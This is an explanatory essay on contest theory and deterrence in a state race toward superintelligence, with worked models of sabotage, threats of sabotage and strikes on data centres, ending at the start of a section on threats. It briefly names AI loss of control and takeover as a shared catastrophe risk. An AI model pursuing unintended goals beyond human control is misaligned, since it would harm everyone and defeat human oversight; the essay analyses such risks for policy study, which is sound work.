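# Sabotage and threats of sabotage between rivals in a dangerous AI race

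## Contests, sabotage and deterrence in a race that endangers everyone

Companies and governments in several countries are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds human ability at most intellectual work. Some researchers expect this to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and think that the first state to control such a system might dominate all the others. It is also possible that nobody would control it. Either outcome gives other states a reason to stop the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds on this point to propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rivals will sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance and that the prospect of sabotage can deter the bid.

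Suppose a government learns that a rival is close to a breakthrough of this kind. It can speed up its own programme to try to get there first, or hold back and hope the rival does the same. It can damage the rival's project, by anything from covert interference with the computers to an open attack on the buildings that house them. Or it can threaten to do so if the rival passes a certain point, and hope it never has to. Do sabotage and the threat of it make a disaster less likely, or do they replace part of the risk of an AI accident with a risk of war?

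Policy analysts have begun to discuss the violent end of this range. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) suggested striking Chinese data centres to keep China from being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Because the entry is machine-written, it is weak evidence of what CNAS recommended, but it does indicate that the option is being discussed. Yet the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has had comparatively little rigorous study, according to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026).

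### The race as a contest

Economists call rivalries like this one contests. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines a contest as a situation in which players spend resources to win a prize and cannot recover them, whether they win or lose. Patent races, lobbying, election campaigns and wars are all examples. Players can spend on effort, which raises their own chance of winning, or on sabotage, which lowers a rival's chance by damaging the rival's performance. The paper gives the example of John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company in the 1890s, who employed salesmen to follow his competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed. This kept the market open to Patterson without improving his own cash registers.

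The rule that turns the players' efforts into their chances of winning is the contest success function. In general it need only satisfy a modest condition: a player's chance never falls when that player tries harder, and never rises when a rival does. The simplest version for two players is

p1 = x1 / (x1 + x2)

where x1 and x2 are the two efforts and p1 is the first player's chance of winning. If the first state puts in three units of effort and the second puts in one, the first wins with a probability of three quarters. The first state can improve on that by adding to x1 or by cutting x2. When sabotage is possible, x1 and x2 therefore stand for effective effort, which is whatever remains after the other side has done its damage. The formula is a modelling convenience and nobody has measured the real odds in an AI race. It also assumes that somebody always wins.

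How much each side should spend depends on how much the other spends, so analysts look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care most about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one of them would have preferred the other shop. An arms race can also be an equilibrium, even if it leaves both sides worse off than mutual restraint would.

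Much of the theory of sabotage concerns employees and firms, and some models of the AI race also have firms as their players. The strategic debate about AI sabotage, however, concerns states, even where the target would be a private company's data centre. Sabotage between states differs in law and in scale. A company that damages a competitor's business often breaks the law and can be taken to court, and the harm is usually lost sales or a worse product. States have no comparable authority above them, the relevant law is the law on the use of force, and the victim may be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

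### A prize for one side and a loss for both

In an ordinary contest, contestants risk only losing. An AI race adds a shared catastrophe risk, which is the chance that the race causes a disaster for every contestant, whoever wins. The usual example is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended and people can no longer stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists AI takeover and gradual disempowerment among the risks that grow under a race. In these cases, no human group ends up with the advantage the states were competing for.

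Competition makes this danger worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that compete for a commercial prize when a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy the stakes of all. A company that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of its better odds of winning but counts only its own share of the added danger, while the rest falls on its competitors. In Gan's calibration, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the computing power each may devote to research would stretch that period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from another group's worked scenario, so these figures illustrate the effect and are not forecasts.

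Formal models differ on whether a large enough shared loss would make rivals stop racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a player who is deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system now or wait while the rival deploys first. Ruin is possible and equally bad either way, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the player deploys to win the prize. Making the catastrophe worse does not change that choice and only widens the range of conditions in which both players rush ahead at an expected loss. Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Pausing becomes each state's best choice if the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the value of a safe victory.

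The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses reduces the danger, or at least the part that comes from its own project. In the race Tan describes, competition is already under way, the rival accelerates by default, and a state that waits still suffers the rival's accident.

Neither model includes sabotage, but Tan's assumptions show why it might appeal. A state that can't protect itself by holding back its own project might do so by stopping its rival's. Damaging the rival's work would raise the state's own chance of winning the prize and lower the chance of an accident in the rival's hands. Patterson could hope only for the first of these benefits. Economists normally regard sabotage as a waste because it uses up resources to destroy something of value, but in a race that endangers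 everyone, part of what it destroys may also be dangerous to the saboteur.

That second gain is far from guaranteed. The saboteur may use its new lead to race on, which would move the danger from one country's project to another's. The victim may cut safety testing to make up for lost time. Even delay alone can raise or lower the risk. In Gan's model, slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months spent living with each dangerous system, and the risk falls only if the first effect is larger. The model also assumes orderly slowdowns during which safety research continues, and a laboratory recovering from an attack might well use the time for something else.

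### Sabotage, threats of sabotage, and fear of attack

Writers on this subject often conflate three acts that need separate analysis: carrying out sabotage, threatening it as a deterrent, and attacking preemptively.

A state that sabotages a rival's project wants to slow or break it, while a state that threatens sabotage wants to change the rival's decision. Sabotage can be secret, and secrecy may help, since a victim who does not know about the damage will neither repair it nor retaliate. A threat has to be known and believed, and if it works, no sabotage takes place. Evidence about one is therefore not automatically evidence about the other. A covert operation could set a programme back by years without deterring anybody, and a threat could deter even if the attack behind it would have failed, provided that the rival believed it would succeed.

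Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect it to fail or to bring retaliation, and its two classic forms are called denial and punishment. An Atlantic Council article (2021) quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer as saying that punishment often involves threatening to destroy much of an opponent's population and industry, while denial means convincing the opponent that he will not reach his goals on the battlefield. In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) describes denial as disrupting the aggressor's military forces ("guns"), which makes the defender more likely to counter the aggression. Punishment makes aggression more harmful to the aggressor by damaging what its civilians value ("butter").

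In an AI race, a threat to disable a rival's project before it is finished is deterrence by denial, because a rival that expects never to finish has less reason to start. A threat to respond with strikes on unrelated targets, or with severe economic measures, is deterrence by punishment. Denial requires a state to find the project and stop it in time, whereas punishment requires only the means to harm something the rival values. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* notes that the two forms overlap. Wrecking an expensive data centre, for example, both halts the work and imposes a heavy cost. Both forms also depend on an implied promise to leave the rival alone if it complies, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has nothing to gain by holding back.

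The third act, striking out of fear of being struck, can be preemptive or preventive. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the United States Air Force, calls an attack preemptive when the attacker believes that the enemy is about to attack and that it is better to strike first than second. An attack is preventive when no enemy attack is imminent but the attacker would rather fight now than later, usually because it expects the enemy to grow stronger. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of preemption, and arguably the only unambiguous preemptive war of the previous hundred years. Israel's raid on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak in 1981 was preventive, and so was the invasion of Iraq in 2003, although the American government called it preemption. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one.

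An attack on a data centre to keep a rival from building superintelligence would ordinarily be preventive, because the attacker fears the power the rival may have later rather than an imminent attack. The decision therefore depends on a forecast, and such forecasts have a poor record. RAND cites the German leaders of 1914, who believed that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat and overestimated how fast its economy was growing. The progress of an AI project is probably harder to judge than the growth of Russian industry, since Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Some cases are borderline because the threat may be years away while the last chance to stop it is now. Israel judged Osirak to be such a case,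 and a rival could see a project on the verge of rapid self-improvement the same way.

Preemption enters by another route. A state that expects an attack on its AI project may decide to hit the forces or networks that would carry it out. The state making the threat can foresee this and has a reason to move earlier than it had planned. Rendall and colleagues warn that fears of a first strike could make states quick on the trigger in a crisis even if those fears were unjustified. (In the race models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues, "preemption" has a different meaning: rushing ahead of a rival, with no attack on anyone.)

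### Accident risk removed and conflict risk added

A judgement on sabotage, or the threat of it, therefore has to weigh how much it reduces the shared risk of catastrophe against the chance that it leads to war, whether through retaliation, a misread signal or a preemptive strike. The reduction depends on how likely a disaster was in the first place and how much less likely it becomes once a project has stopped, slowed or never begun. Sabotage can succeed technically and still raise total risk if it delays a project that was unlikely to cause a disaster and starts a war. Even a threat that is never carried out can change both risks, because a frightened rival may slow its research, prepare to fight, or do both.

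The size of the risk from conflict is disputed. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war and set out what the answer depends on. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it would. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

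Some reasons to doubt that sabotage would lead to war are also reasons to doubt that it would make the race safer. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction will not start a war over it, but they will not sabotage a dangerous project either. A cyberattack too weak to stop a programme leaves most of the accident risk in place.

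## What contest theory says about sabotage

A contestant who can sabotage rivals as well as put in effort has to decide how much of each to do. More sabotage is worthwhile as long as the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the winner's and the loser's rewards, outweighs the added drawbacks, which include the work itself, the trouble of hiding it and any punishment that follows. Chowdhury and Gürtler use this comparison to explain when rivals sabotage each other and what might stop them.

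### Larger prizes, fewer rivals

The economics of sabotage began largely with a puzzle about pay. Personnel managers often argue that fairly equal salaries reduce conflict among staff, but equal pay might just as well demoralise the best employees. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, showed why the managers could be right. When pay depends on how employees compare with each other, an employee can get ahead by working harder or by making a colleague's work worse. Narrowing the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's weakens both incentives. The firm gains if the sabotage it avoids would have destroyed more output than the lost effort would have produced. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview*, stresses that this gain is not guaranteed and is most likely in organisations where destructive behaviour is already widespread.

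Lazear argues that a larger gap between the winner's and loser's prizes leads to more sabotage, and laboratory experiments mostly support him. In a model by Chen (2003), sabotage stays the same whatever the gap, but only under restrictive assumptions about output and costs. If the first state to control superintelligence could dominate all the others, the gap between winning and losing would be about as large as possible. By Lazear's reasoning, rivals would then invest heavily and sabotage each other heavily.

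Adding contestants weakens the incentive for sabotage. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied lobbyists and called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Effort improves a contestant's chances against every rival, and the contestant keeps the whole benefit, whereas damaging one rival helps everybody except the victim, though only the saboteur spends resources on it. If one of ten equal contestants knocks out another, the saboteur's chance of winning rises from 10 to about 11 per cent, and so does that of each of the eight bystanders. With three contestants, the saboteur's chance rises from 33 to 50 per cent, and with two, from 50 to 100 per cent.

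The theory therefore predicts the most sabotage in a race between two states, and a third or fourth serious contender should reduce it. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that this effect disappears when one act of sabotage harms all of a contestant's opponents, because no unharmed rivals are left to share the gain. An attack on a supplier that every other AI project depended on might be such an act.

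### Two equal rivals, worked in full

The two-sided case is simple enough to solve by hand. Each side chooses effort x, which costs 1 per unit, and sabotage s, which costs k per unit. The winner gets a prize worth V and the loser gets nothing. Sabotage by the rival divides a side's effort by 1 + s, so the first side's effective effort is x1/(1 + s2). If s2 is 0.25, for example, a fifth of the first side's effort goes to waste. Putting effective effort into the simple contest success function and clearing the fractions gives

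p1 = x1(1 + s1) / [x1(1 + s1) + x2(1 + s2)]

and the first side's expected payoff is V·p1 − x1 − k·s1.

A small increase in effort raises p1 at the rate p1(1 − p1)/x1, and a small increase in sabotage raises it at the rate p1(1 − p1)/(1 + s1). The first side stops adding to each when the gain, multiplied by the value of the prize, has fallen to the cost:

V·p1(1 − p1)/x1 = 1

V·p1(1 − p1)/(1 + s1) = k

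Equal rivals have equal chances of winning, so p1 is 1/2 and p1(1 − p1) is 1/4. Then x = V/4 and 1 + s = V/(4k). If V is less than 4k, the second formula makes s negative, which means that sabotage is not worthwhile and neither side commits any.

With V = 100 and k = 20, each side chooses effort x = 25 and sabotage s = 0.25. Without sabotage, each would also spend 25 on effort, for a payoff of 50 − 25 = 25. With sabotage, each spends another 5 (a quarter of a unit at 20 per unit), but the attacks cancel out, so the odds stay even and the payoff falls to 20. Both sides would be better off if both stopped. If only one stopped, it would save 5, but its chance of winning would drop to about 44 per cent and its payoff to 19.4.

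| Prize V | Unit cost of sabotage k | Effort x | Sabotage s | Effective effort | Payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | sabotage impossible | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 25 | 0.25 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 20 | 50 | 1.5 | 20 | 20 |

Once the prize is large enough to make sabotage worthwhile, each side's effective effort and payoff both equal k, the unit cost of sabotage, regardless of the prize's size. Doubling the prize from 100 to 200 doubles spending on effort and multiplies sabotage by six, but neither project makes more progress or earns a higher payoff. Cheaper sabotage hurts both sides, even though both can use it.

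Effort stays at 25 in this example because the damage is proportional, or multiplicative. Each side loses a fifth of its effort, so an extra one per cent of effort still improves the odds by the same amount as before.

The result also depends on how sharply the outcome responds to effort. Suppose each side's effective effort is raised to a power r before the two are compared. A small lead then counts for more as r grows, and the solutions become x = rV/4 and 1 + s = rV/(4k). Moving r from 1 to 1.2 in the example raises effort from 25 to 30 and doubles sabotage from 0.25 to 0.5. In *Sabotage*, a chapter of their book on contests, Beviá and Corchón (2024) describe this as a trade-off between meritocracy and sabotage. The more reliably a contest rewards the better performance, the more a contestant gains by damaging a rival's. An AI race in which a lead of a few months decided the winner would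 have a high r.

### Does sabotage make rivals try less?

In many models, contestants who expect sabotage reduce their effort, which Chowdhury and Gürtler call a discouragement effect. But Konrad finds that sabotage can increase lobbying effort and the share of the prize's value that lobbyists spend fighting over it. The effect on effort depends largely on how sabotage does its damage, and some of the disagreement is about what counts as effort.

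Amegashie describes a model he published in 2012, in which each side first spends resources on making its rival's effort more expensive and then chooses its own effort. When the prize is below a certain size, nobody commits sabotage and effort grows with the prize. Above that size, effort stops growing and a larger prize only increases sabotage. The worked case behaves in the same way if sabotage multiplies the rival's unit cost by 1 + s instead of dividing its effort. With V = 100 and k = 20, each side still spends 25 on effort, but gets only 20 units because each unit costs 1.25. Sabotage has reduced the work done by a fifth, but someone who looked only at budgets would conclude that it had discouraged nobody. In an AI race, a government might likewise maintain or increase its spending while sabotage slowed the research.

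In other models, sabotage subtracts from the rival's output. In Münster's *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (2006), a contestant's output is what their effort produces, minus the damage done by each rival, plus an element of luck. Subtracting damage does not by itself make the victim's next unit of effort less productive, so any fall in effort must have another cause. One possible cause is the cost of effort, which Münster notes depends in Chen's model on the sum of a contestant's effort and sabotage. Under that assumption, time spent on sabotage makes further effort more costly, so people who sabotage more also work less. This probably matters less for states than for employees, since the people who could run a covert operation are mostly not the people who could build an advanced AI system.

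Inequality between rivals can lower effort even when damage is proportional. Suppose only one side in the worked case can commit sabotage, and can do so easily (k = 4). It chooses s = 3, which cuts the effect of the victim's effort to a quarter of normal, and wins with 80 per cent probability. Both sides reduce their effort from 25 to 16, because extra effort is worth most when the result is in doubt and sabotage has made the result much less doubtful.

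Contests with several rounds give contestants another reason to hold back. In work by Gürtler and Münster (2010) that the survey covers, a contestant who does well early becomes the obvious target later, so contestants avoid taking the lead. This reason disappears if one contestant gets so far ahead that sabotage can't close the gap, because attacking the leader is then pointless. States can also hide how far ahead they are.

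*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) has no result about sabotage, because its players choose only how much effort to make and cannot attack each other. It uses "suppression" to mean that extra effort by the leading player makes the trailing player's effort less effective. The paper does give a reason for caution about the simple ratio formula, which has suppression built into it. In a patent race where discoveries leak to competitors, the leader's work can make the follower's more effective, and some familiar conclusions of contest theory then change. The same could be true of AI research that spreads through publications or departing staff.

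Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that discouraging effort saves resources when the effort is wasteful, as in much lobbying. Discouraging effort could also help when that effort adds to a shared risk of catastrophe. But sabotage helps in these ways only if it reduces the harmful effort, and in the worked case spending on effort does not fall.

### Who attacks whom

Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that a saboteur with several rivals usually targets the most capable one. They compare this to a three-way duel, in which the best shot may not be the most likely to survive because the other two both aim at him. Münster's model explains why this happens in contests with at least three contestants who know each other well. Sabotaging a weak rival does little for someone who would then lose to a strong one, so everyone concentrates on the strongest. This brings the contestants' chances closer together.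 In the simplest version of the model, where damage rises in proportion to sabotage and the cost depends only on the total amount of sabotage, everyone who takes part has the same chance of winning, however much they differ in ability. The most capable contestant may then decide not to compete. Münster also finds that contestants who are easier to sabotage suffer more of it, so a weak contestant with poor defences may be sabotaged too.

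Sabotage concentrates on favourites partly because there is only one prize. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, find that awarding several prizes can turn sabotage towards weaker opponents. When second place also earns a prize, a contestant may care more about avoiding last place than about finishing first, and the surest way to avoid last place is to push a weak rival into it.

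With only two contestants, neither can choose its target, so the question is which side commits more sabotage. In a model by Deutscher and colleagues (2013), which the survey describes, the weaker side does. Its effort brings a lower return, so it makes less effort and turns to sabotage as a substitute. In the two-player model in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (Liu, Lu, Riyanto and colleagues, 2024), however, the more productive side does not necessarily suffer more attacks, and sabotage can be greater when the two sides are close in productivity.

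A small change to the worked case shows how both these results can arise. Let the second side's effort cost 1.5 per unit instead of 1, and keep V at 100 and k at 20. The first side now wins with a probability of 60 per cent, so p1(1 − p1) falls from 0.25 to 0.24, and both sides choose s = 0.2 instead of 0.25. The stronger side suffers as much sabotage as the weaker one, and both commit less than equally matched sides would, because sabotage changes the probability of winning most when the contest is close.

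The two models differ on when sabotage is most likely in a race between states. Under Liu and colleagues' model, the danger could be greatest while the two projects are level and decline if one pulls ahead. Under Deutscher and colleagues' model, the state that falls behind becomes more likely to commit sabotage. Their result depends on that state being able to switch from research to sabotage, which may be harder for a government than switching from attacking to fouling is for a football team.

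The strongest contestant can also be the saboteur. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) studies a knockout competition in which contestants can interfere with matches they are not playing in. With some combinations of contestants, only the most able contestant does so, because it has the most to gain from reaching the next round and wants an easier opponent there. A state leading the AI race might have a similar reason to hold back a country that is not yet a serious competitor.

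When the contestants are teams, the usual target can change again. Gürtler (2008) shows that it may be best to direct all sabotage at the opposing team's weakest member. His argument assumes that each member's effort has diminishing returns and that members depend on each other's contributions, so the team suffers most when its weakest member does less. A national AI project resembles a team in this respect, since it needs computing power, electricity and skilled staff at the same time. The finding that saboteurs target the strongest rival therefore does little to predict which part of that rival's project they would attack.

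### Remedies for sabotage, and the missing designer

An employer or a sports federation that runs a contest can change its rules. Lazear's remedy is to reduce the gap between prizes, and some economists recommend not holding a contest at all where sabotage is a serious threat. Liu and colleagues calculate the best gap for an employer who can adjust nothing else. It gets smaller as sabotage becomes more effective and larger as sabotage becomes more burdensome for the saboteur. Sometimes the employer does best to tolerate a little sabotage, because eliminating it would reduce workers' effort too much. The abstract of *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage* reports another remedy, in which two unequal contestants first choose how large a prize to aim for, and a more ambitious target makes their effort more burdensome. In equilibrium, neither then sabotages the other.

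A designer can also make sabotage harder or more costly. Lazear suggested keeping contestants physically apart. Amegashie recounts that before the break-up of AT&T, the American telephone company, its president usually came from a subsidiary, apparently because candidates who worked together at head office did more to undermine each other. Penalties work better if the organiser gives a disqualified contestant's prize to someone else, since contestants then have a reason to avoid sabotage so that they can receive the prize if a rival is caught. In the worked case, raising the unit cost of sabotage from 20 to 25 ends it and brings each side's payoff back to 25.

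Deciding how much information to reveal is harder for the designer. Hiding interim scores protects the leader, because rivals don't know whom to attack. But identifying saboteurs requires openness, and it lets victims retaliate, which deters some sabotage in laboratory experiments. Chowdhury and Gürtler warn, however, that retaliation can provoke more retaliation, escalating until everyone ends up with the worst outcome.

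States have no contest designer to do any of this for them. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that war has none, and Sorokin and Matros list conflict among the contests that nobody designs. The gap between winning and losing an AI race would depend on what the technology can do and how the winner behaves. Rivals could narrow it by agreeing to share the benefits, but the winner might break the agreement once it was strong enough, a difficulty that scholars of war call a commitment problem. The nearest thing to a penalty for sabotage is retaliation by the victim, who must first identify the attacker.

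Protection is the main exception, because a state can protect its own project without anyone's permission. In the worked case, if only the first side becomes immune to sabotage, its payoff before subtracting the cost of protection rises from 20 to about 26, while the second side's stays at 20. If both become immune, each gets 25 before that cost. Protection therefore looks attractive in an ordinary contest, although money spent on it produces nothing else of value. Protecting both sides also raises each side's effective effort from 20 back to 25, which may be undesirable if the race is dangerous because of its speed.

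## A worked model of sabotage when racing endangers everyone

The earlier model of a contest between two equal rivals leaves out the shared risk of catastrophe. This section adds that risk and then covers the case where one state only threatens sabotage. The model is an invented illustration and isn't based on a published study. Its numbers are not real-world estimates, but they keep the arithmetic easy and help show which assumptions matter.

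### The nearest published models

No published contest model seems to combine sabotage with a loss that falls on every contestant, though the literature is scattered and one may well exist. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes close. It presents a series of games between the United States and China that includes mutual sabotage and, in the last version, existential risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* includes the shared danger, but its firms choose between speed and safety, not whether to sabotage each other.

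Among contest models with sabotage, the closest to this one concerns prizes that not everybody wants. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, give the example of regions competing to host an airport. Some residents of the winning region would gain from the jobs, while others would suffer from the noise and pollution. The model has two groups, and each member can spend resources on helping their own group win or on sabotaging its chances. A group's effective effort is what its members spend on winning minus what they spend on sabotage, with the sabotage weighted by how well it works. This total can be negative, and if it is negative for both groups, the group with the lower total is more likely to lose.

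In each group, either the keenest supporter works to win the prize or the strongest opponent works to lose it, and everyone else does nothing. Suppose the keenest supporter in each group would gain a if their group won, the strongest opponent would lose b, and a unit of sabotage cancels a unit of effort. If a is at least twice b, nobody commits sabotage. If b is at least twice a, the supporters make no effort and the opponents in both groups sabotage their own side, so the groups compete to lose.

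With a = 100, each supporter spends 25 and each group has an even chance of winning. An opponent who would lose 40 expects to lose 20. She could avoid that loss only by spending 25 to cancel her own group's effort completely, so she does nothing. Cancelling part of it isn't worthwhile either, because the first units of sabotage reduce the group's chances least. An opponent who would lose 60 expects to lose 30 and would spend the 25, but then the supporters would want to change their spending too. When neither a nor b is at least twice the other, the model has no equilibrium in which everyone spends a fixed amount.

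Shinohara also studies teams whose members can sabotage each other, and finds that adding teams always increases the share of the prize's value that contestants use up fighting over it. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Gürtler and Münster (2013) in which contestants who fear becoming targets may sabotage themselves.

A country divided over whether to build superintelligence would resemble a region divided over whether to host an airport, except that the airport's noise affects only the region that wins it, while an AI catastrophe would also reach the country that lost the race. People who feared AI and sabotaged only their own country's project would still be in danger from the rival's.

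### The race without sabotage

Two equal states each choose an effort x, which costs 1 per unit, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each unit of effort by either side also adds 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point, to the probability of a catastrophe that would cost each side 400. A unit of effort therefore adds 0.0025 × 400 = 1 to the expected loss of both states, whichever of them makes it. The first side's expected payoff is

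100·p1 − x1 − (x1 + x2)

where p1 is its chance of winning and the last term is its expected loss from a catastrophe. As in the earlier contest, an extra unit of effort is worth 25/x to each of two equal rivals. It now costs 2, half in resources and half in added danger, so each side stops at x = 12.5. Without the danger it would have gone on to 25. Total effort is 25, the shared catastrophe risk is 6.25 per cent, and each side's payoff is 50 − 12.5 − 25 = 12.5.

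Neither side takes account of the danger it creates for the other. If both did, each would count every unit of effort as a loss of 3 and stop at about 8.3 units. The risk would fall to about 4.2 per cent, and each side's payoff would double to 25.

A worse catastrophe makes both sides more cautious in this model because each side's own effort adds to the danger. If the probability of catastrophe were 6.25 per cent whatever they did, the expected loss of 25 would not affect their choices. Each side would exert 25, as if there were no danger, and get a payoff of zero. The loss cancels out in the same way in Tan's model, described earlier.

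### Case A: damage makes a project less dangerous

Each side can now sabotage the other at a cost of 20 per unit. As before, sabotage of s divides the victim's effort by 1 + s, giving its effective effort, y. How sabotage affects the catastrophe risk depends on whether the danger comes from a state's effort or from what its project achieves. In Case A it comes from what the project achieves, so setting a project back also makes it less dangerous.

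To add one unit of effective effort, a side must now spend 1 + s, and the unit still adds 1 to its own expected loss. The full cost is 2 + s. Setting that equal to the gain of 25/y gives

y = 25/(2 + s)

Sabotage brings two gains. A small increase in s improves the saboteur's odds, which is worth 25/(1 + s), and it makes the rival's project less dangerous, which is worth y/(1 + s). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names both as possible motives for states. Each side stops when the two gains together equal the cost of 20:

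1 + s = (25 + y)/20

Substituting the second equation into the first gives y² + 45y = 500, so y is about 9.2 and s about 0.71. Each side's effort is about 15.8, of which about 9.2 has any effect. The risk of catastrophe falls from 6.25 to about 4.6 per cent.

Both states are still worse off, with each one's payoff falling from 12.5 to about 1.6. The lower risk is worth 6.6 to each state, but sabotage costs it 14.2 and the extra effort another 3.3. Each state spends more on effort because part of that spending no longer endangers it. With s at 0.71, a unit of spending produces only 0.58 units of effective effort and so adds only 0.58 to the spender's expected loss, which lowers the unit's full cost from 2 to 1.58.

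Sabotage therefore lacks the benefit here that Chowdhury and Gürtler see in lobbying contests, where it can discourage wasteful effort. The risk falls only because so much of the effort achieves nothing.

If one side gave up sabotage alone, its payoff would fall from 1.6 to about −3.8, even if it adjusted its effort as well as it could. If both sides agreed to stop sabotaging each other and limit their effort to 9.2, the risk would still be 4.6 per cent, but each would have a payoff of about 22. Both would then be tempted to cheat, since each would gain by exerting a little more effort.

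In Case A, countries outside the race would gain from the attacks that leave both rivals worse off, if nothing else changed, because they bear the risk of a catastrophe but put no resources into racing or sabotage. Whether sabotage does any good in this case therefore depends on whose losses are counted.

The shared danger also makes sabotage more likely. In the ordinary contest with the same prize, neither side sabotages the other if sabotage costs 25 or more per unit, whereas in Case A that threshold is 37.5. Lowering the cost reduces both the catastrophe risk and the payoffs. At 10 per unit, the risk is about 3 per cent, but each side's payoff is −2.2, worse than if the race had never begun.

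Sharing the prize would achieve more than sabotage does. If the winner kept 75 and gave 25 to the loser, each side would exert 6.25 and sabotage at 20 per unit would no longer be worthwhile. The risk would fall to about 3.1 per cent, and each side's payoff would rise to about 31. Tan also finds that sharing the prize, for example through "windfall clauses" that commit the winner to give part of it away, can remove the pressure to deploy a dangerous system at an expected loss. Sharing works only if the loser can trust the winner to pay.

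### Case B: the danger survives the damage

In Case B, the catastrophe risk depends on all the effort a state puts in, including the part that sabotage wastes. This could happen if the danger came from running experiments with powerful systems, and sabotage spoiled the results without preventing the experiments. A state that repeated the spoiled experiments would take the same risk again.

The only benefit of sabotage is then better odds of winning, so its level is set by the same condition as in an ordinary contest: 25/(1 + s) = 20, which gives s = 0.25. Effort still costs 2 per unit, so each side exerts 12.5 units and the risk stays at 6.25 per cent. The two sides' sabotage cancels out, but it costs each side 5 and lowers its payoff from 12.5 to 7.5.

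| | Effort | Sabotage | Effective effort | Catastrophe risk | Payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 6.25% | 12.5 |
| Case A: danger follows effective effort | 15.8 | 0.71 | 9.2 | 4.6% | 1.6 |
| Case B: danger follows all effort | 12.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 6.25% | 7.5 |

Real projects probably fall between these cases. If half the danger came from effective effort and half from all effort, the risk would be about 5.7 per cent, so sabotage would reduce the risk by roughly a third as much as in Case A.

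If both states made their projects immune to sabotage, each would recover a payoff of 12.5 in either case, before subtracting the cost of protection. This would raise the catastrophe risk in Case A from 4.6 back to 6.25 per cent, but it would not reduce safety in Case B.

Both cases assume that a unit of work is equally dangerous before and after an attack. This may make sabotage look safer than it is, because a state trying to catch up may skip safety work. If efforts stay at their Case A levels but haste makes each unit of effective effort about 36 per cent more dangerous, sabotage no longer reduces the risk.

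### How much risk of war cancels the gain

So far, sabotage in the model could not lead to war. Suppose instead that each unit of sabotage, which is enough to halve a rival's effective effort, carries some probability of starting a war as bad as the catastrophe. In Case A the two sides commit a total of about 1.42 units, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1.64 percentage points. If the risk of war doesn't change their behaviour, it cancels this gain once the probability of war reaches 1.64/1.42, or about 1.15 per cent, per unit. If a war were only half as bad as the catastrophe, the threshold would double to about 2.3 per cent.

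Sensible governments would commit less sabotage once they took the chance of war into account. Allowing for this, and assuming each side would lose 400 in a war, raises the threshold only slightly, to about 1.3 per cent. Between 1.3 and about 4.4 per cent, both sides still commit sabotage, and it raises total risk. Each is willing to take the chance because it counts only its own loss from a war and ignores the other side's. Above 4.4 per cent, the fear of war stops sabotage altogether.

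In Case B there is no gain to cancel. Any chance of war makes sabotage harmful to safety as well as wasteful.

### Threatening sabotage instead

A threat can improve on these results because, if it works, nobody has to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for MAIM on this possibility and compare MAIM to the nuclear standoff, in which neither side dares attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which states keep AI capabilities low by threatening each other's projects with sabotage that escalates from cyberattacks to destroying data centres.

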